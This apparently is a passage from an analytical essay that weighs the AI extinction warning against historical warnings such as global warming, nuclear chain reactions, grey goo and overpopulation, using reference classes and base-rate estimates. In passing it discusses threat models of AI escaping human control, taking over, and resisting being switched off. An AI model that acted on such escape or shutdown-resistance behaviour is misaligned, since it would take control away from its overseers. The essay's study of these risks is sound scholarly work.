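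| Who carried it? | Mostly outsiders, from the 1990s to the mid-2010s | Callendar, an outsider | Szilard, a neighbouring expert who became an insider | Drexler's circle, then Joy | Ehrlich, a neighbouring expert, with businessmen and conservationists |
| How did the field answer? | A rebuttal, long neglect, a sceptical panel; now divided | A misleading experiment, then neglect | Polite disbelief | Mostly silence, then rejection | Specialists disagreed |
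| What moved the field? | Much more capable machines, which moved part of it | Measurements and better physics | Fission and a count of neutrons | Nothing | Harvests and birth rates, which moved it away |
| What interests did the warners have? | Mixed: donations and company valuations, but also lost jobs | Hardly any | Fear of Germany | A research programme to promote | Fame, for Ehrlich |
| How did it turn out? | Unknown | Vindicated | Vindicated | Untested and largely abandoned | The famine forecast failed |

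### The order of events

In the histories of both AI and global warming, an insider had the idea early and another insider soon gave a confident reason to dismiss it. The field then neglected it for decades while people outside it kept the idea going, and leading insiders took it up when new evidence arrived. The timescales are also similar. Arrhenius's paper came 83 years before the Charney report, and Turing's first talk came 72 years before the extinction statement of 2023. None of the other cases followed this pattern. Szilard's colleagues were persuaded in about five years, Drexler's critics never were, and population specialists moved away from Ehrlich.

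But insiders returned to the climate and AI warnings for different reasons. Plass and Keeling tested Callendar's claims about radiation and the buildup of carbon dioxide in the air. Hinton and Bengio had new evidence of how capable machines were becoming, but they relied much more on arguments for the other half of the AI warning, that people would be unable to correct such machines.

AI now has something like Keeling's curve, since anyone can see that the machines are improving, but nothing like Charney's range, which told people roughly how much warming to expect from a given rise in carbon dioxide. The years between the two are therefore the better comparison for AI today. In 1970, Helmut Landsberg knew that carbon dioxide was increasing and was still not alarmed. He was wrong because of the physics of the atmosphere, so a similar order of events doesn't mean that today's AI sceptics are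 wrong too.

### The conduct of the builders

The warning about AI helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI, much as Szilard's warning helped to start the Manhattan Project, whereas nobody burned coal because of Arrhenius. Transformer's *Book review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book calls the warnings about AI's power "not just alarming, but intoxicating", and mentions the young Greg Brockman, later a co-founder of OpenAI. Szilard went from warning about the bomb to pressing the government to build it, while Yudkowsky, as Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out, founded his institute to build a superintelligence and only later tried to prevent one. In both cases the builders' main excuse for hurrying was that somebody worse might succeed first.

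But a bomb is meant to destroy things, while nobody is trying to build a machine that escapes control. The closer nuclear parallel is the fear that a bomb test might set fire to the air, because that would have been an accident. The physicists could assess that risk by comparing the heat a fire would gain with the heat it would lose, but AI companies have no similar calculation for the risk of losing control.

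The resemblance to the nuclear case is also suspect because it rests on how builders behave. The seven questions hardly cover that, so anyone who stresses it has added an eighth question after seeing the answers. Drexler also wanted his own side to develop assemblers first, and nanotechnology might well have had its own race if they had worked. The nuclear comparison is therefore useful for guessing what companies and governments will do with a powerful technology, but it is very weak evidence about whether that technology will get out of control.

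### Before 2013

The comparison with nanomachines is mostly accurate, which is uncomfortable for people who worry about AI. Both warnings came from the same circle of enthusiasts, who had no working machine to point to in either case, and official panels were sceptical of both.

But someone who knew the older papers could have told the AI and grey goo cases apart. Wiener and Good had warned about machines long before, and Minsky had warned about AI in 1984. Feynman had not warned of any danger, and no chemist of Minsky's standing had warned about grey goo. The two cases looked alike mainly to people who judged them by who was discussing them at the time, as most people did.

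An observer in 2009 who used nanomachines as the reference class for AI would have expected AI not to arrive and the warning about it to fade. Both predictions would have been wrong within 15 years, even though the resemblance was real.

Population is the poorest match of the four, but it has one lesson for people warning about AI. Ehrlich gave a date and a number, so everyone could see that he was wrong. Most statements about AI and extinction give neither. Dario Amodei came closer in September 2026, when he said he feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. If they clearly can't do that by late 2027, sceptics will be able to cite his warning much as they cite Ehrlich's prediction of famine. Unlike Ehrlich, though, Amodei could explain why it didn't happen, because he said more work on safeguards could prevent it.

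### An insider warning with a gap

A simpler account of AI's history gives the outsiders no role. In this account, Turing, Wiener and Good gave the warning, but it lapsed because early computers were weak. Russell, Hinton and Bengio revived it when computers were powerful, and the outsiders' mailing lists in the years between contributed nothing to that revival.

This is partly right, since Wiener and Russell both raised their questions without the outsiders' help. But the argument that a machine would resist being switched off came from Omohundro and Bostrom, and Bengio learned of it from Russell's book. Russell might have thought of it on his own, since the argument is short and he is a capable researcher, although there is no way to confirm this.

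This account also treats Wiener as an insider, although John McCarthy named the field partly to get away from cybernetics. SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reproduces a review in which McCarthy wrote that many of the supposed influences on AI's pioneers had not influenced him "except negatively". Wiener's status as an insider depends on the field's recognition and so, oddly, on McCarthy's choice of a name.

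A rough count shows how much such labels matter. A past case gets one point for each of the first six questions on which it clearly matches AI.

- **Global warming** gets four points, for who spoke first, who carried the warning, how the field answered and what moved it.
- **Nanomachines** also get four, for being a warning early on, who carried it, how the field answered and the warners' interests.
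- **The chain reaction** gets two, for being a warning early on and for the new evidence that moved the field.

If Wiener counts as an outsider and Turing's remarks are too slight to be a warning, the first real warning about AI came from outside the field. Global warming then drops to three points and nanomachines rise to five. The scores are different if Wiener remains an insider and Shane Legg counts as an insider who carried the warning, which is reasonable from 2010, when he co-founded DeepMind. Outsiders then no longer carried it more or less alone, so global warming and nanomachines each drop from four points to three. The chain reaction rises from two points to three because Szilard also warned from inside his field. Counting Legg also means the resemblance to nanotechnology ends in about 2010 instead of about 2013.

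Giving equal points is a crude method, because what moved a field matters more than whether its critics had something to sell. Global warming is still the best match if only the order of events counts and the original labels are kept. That seems the most defensible answer, but relabeling one or two people is enough to put it in doubt.

### Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra

In Greek myth, Cassandra foretells disasters correctly and nobody believes her. In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy, two former White House national security officials, asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra. *Warnings* studies disasters that somebody had foreseen, such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and uses them to devise a "Cassandra coefficient" for judging new warnings.

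The coefficient covers the warning, the people who have to act on it, the person giving it and that person's critics (The Washington Times, 2017). Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors, including whether the event has happened before and whether the person giving the warning has an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy wanted an analyst to weigh the factors by judgement, without a formula. They then examined seven current dangers, including pandemics, asteroids and AI. On rising seas, The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* features the climate scientist James Hansen, whose models the Charney panel had assessed. Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras therefore included a clear insider as well as Yudkowsky.

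Clarke and Eddy compared the warnings about AI to those before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) used the same disaster but was more careful about its limits. He noted that the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and that an organisation already had the authority to assess their advice. Neither was true of advanced AI. The *Challenger* warning came from insiders and concerned a machine that had already been built, so it resembles Evan Hubinger's position at Anthropic in 2026 more than Yudkowsky's in 2017.

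The coefficient has a more general problem. An irritating messenger or an unprecedented event may explain why people ignored a true warning, but these traits help identify true warnings only if false ones have them less often, and Clarke and Eddy mostly studied true ones. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* of *Warnings* makes this point from experience. The reviewer, an investor, reports ignoring most of the thousands of competent people who warn that some company is in trouble, because the right warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. The reviewer also applied the coefficient to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose fraud many finance experts had suspected. Those warnings were true, but the coefficient gave them a fairly low priority.

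We also can't call AI a vindicated outsider warning until we know how it turns out. Yudkowsky took the possibility of very powerful AI seriously when most AI researchers did not, and that judgment has held up well. But his central claim is about what such a machine would do to people, and no event has settled that yet. He told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody could know which, so they had no predicted date to check either. Eddy has since become a supporter, and the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Eddy's endorsement, "This is our warning". The endorsement reflects Eddy's greater confidence in the warning but adds no new evidence for it.

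### A prophecy of the end

Price quotes critics from *The Washington Post* who thought the claims about AI and extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research". *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, develops the comparison. It draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who found that popular books on robotics share a pattern with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, history ends, a new world begins and people receive glorified new bodies. The robotics writers relied on evolution instead of God.

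The religious pattern fits the Extropians' hopes for long lives and uploaded minds rather well, but it fits their fears less well. Yudkowsky became alarmed when he gave up the belief that superintelligence would naturally be good, and in his later view, paradise is possible only if people first solve a technical problem. Wiener's bottle factory has no religious pattern.

The essay also compares the predictions of climate scientists and AI researchers. It cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and ten were close to the observed rate. AI researchers had often promised too much. A 1973 British report found that most of them were disappointed, and Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with few results.

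That was a fair criticism of people who predicted that AI would arrive soon. It is much weaker now, because Hinton and Bengio expected today's abilities to come later than they did. The comparison with climate models is still a good one, because climate scientists had a tested theory linking cause to effect, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

The essay also argues that everyone who has predicted the end of the world has been wrong. But nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would find only failed predictions, however dangerous the past had been. Those failures are a good reason to distrust prophets who get their dates from scripture, since that method has failed many times, but they are hardly evidence about an argument that doesn't use it. The author seems to accept something like this, and concludes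 that AI poses a real risk when considered apart from the religious story.

### A case without precedent

Looking for a match may be a mistake. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the usual candidates (the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people) as too unlike extinction from AI. A 2026 essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, instead splits the danger into thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and finds historical examples for each. The examples make each failure seem less fanciful, but they can't show how likely the failures are to occur together in a machine.

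The economist Zach Freitas-Groff made the most thorough attempt to derive numbers from precedents. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) grants that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented, but argues that reference classes are still the right place to start. His classes are sets of events, such as new inventions or the arrival of a clever species, rather than sets of warnings, so he estimates how dangerous things turn out to be, not how often worried people are right.

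One class consists of inventions that might have seemed threatening enough to cause extinction. None has done so. If *n* is the number of inventions, his method gives

chance of extinction = 0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Freitas-Groff started from a Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption for someone who knows nothing yet, which puts the 0.5 in the numerator. In one version he sorted the inventions into nine broad categories and got a 5% chance over 50 years. For the same history, a different standard assumption, that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, gives 1 in 11, or about 9%. He says these figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, and he thinks they are probably too high.

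The class he weighted most heavily compares AI to the emergence of an intelligent species. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after people arrived. But people are only one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven seem to have caused no extinctions, so the average is about 6% across great apes and about 0.1% across the roughly 450 species of primate. All three figures are defensible readings of the same record, though the highest is about 450 times the lowest.

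Across all his reference classes, Freitas-Groff put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control were far higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He called the work rough and did not want anyone to treat it as definitive.

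His best reply to the sceptics is that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who is very worried is probably thinking of what people did to other animals, while someone who is calm may be thinking of known dangers such as asteroids and exploding stars, for which his averages over 50 years are about 0.005% or less. The range is too wide to choose between these comparisons. But if AI has no precedent, lists of past false alarms don't help the sceptics either. People have also warned about machines before, so even if the machine itself would be unprecedented, past cases can still show how such warnings spread and how experts respond to them.

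### Two out of four

Events have vindicated two of the four warnings, so it is tempting to say that a warning like the one about AI has an even chance of being right. The usual calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *v* of *n* warnings have come true, the estimate is

(*v* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Two out of four gives an estimate of 3/6, or 50%. On these assumptions, the true rate has a 90% chance of being between about 19% and 81%, so this evidence barely narrows it down.

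One can argue for leaving out the nuclear case, because Szilard was an insider by the time it mattered and the dispute about AI is largely over whether to believe a warning that outsiders carried. Without it, the estimate is 40%, with an interval from about 10% to 75%. Adding recombinant DNA, lead and particle colliders to the original four gives three successes out of seven, an estimate of 44% and an interval from about 19% to 71%. Even if all four of the main warnings had come true, the true rate could easily be as low as 55%.

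These intervals are also too narrow, because the formula is meant for cases drawn at random from a larger set of warnings, and these were not. They make a useful contrast because two succeeded and two did not, but picking cases for that balance gives 50% however often warnings come true in general.

### Which warnings people remember

A longer list would help only if the people who compiled it chose warnings without being influenced by whether they came true. Suppose 20 of every 100 warnings are true. If people remember half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones, they remember ten true and eight false. More than half of the warnings they remember came true, although the real rate is one in five. Someone who collects stories of foolish panics will underestimate the rate.

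Both sides of the AI debate choose cases this way. Marc Andreessen's list of past panics contained only false alarms. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, Yudkowsky and Soares chose Chernobyl and the *Titanic* to show that people play down catastrophic risks.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample, because he took his 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a list that another researcher had published in 1977, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. The same formula gives 58%, with an interval from about 43% to 71%. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaigning groups.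 The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it proved true.

On Mazur's evidence, the AI warning would have looked doubtful in 2005, when it came mainly from a small institute that raised money to prevent the danger, and more credible once researchers like Russell took it up. But his cases mostly involved hazards like drugs and pesticides, where scientists could look for sick people or animals. His sample contains no warnings about extinction, which may not come true at a similar rate. There were exceptions even within his subject. Rachel Carson attacked the pesticide DDT as a journalist and a citizen, and her warning about wildlife was sound.

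False alarms are also hard to count. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings contained only true warnings that people had failed to act on. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precautions and received none they thought suitable. In a later volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and another third were still undecided. Only four met the paper's definition of a false alarm, including the 1976 American campaign against swine flu.

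They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. That conclusion depends heavily on their definition, which counted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk they feared was absent. Grey goo would meet neither condition, since no government regulated assemblers and nobody has shown them to be harmless. Someone who asks only whether the predicted disaster happened would call it a false alarm.
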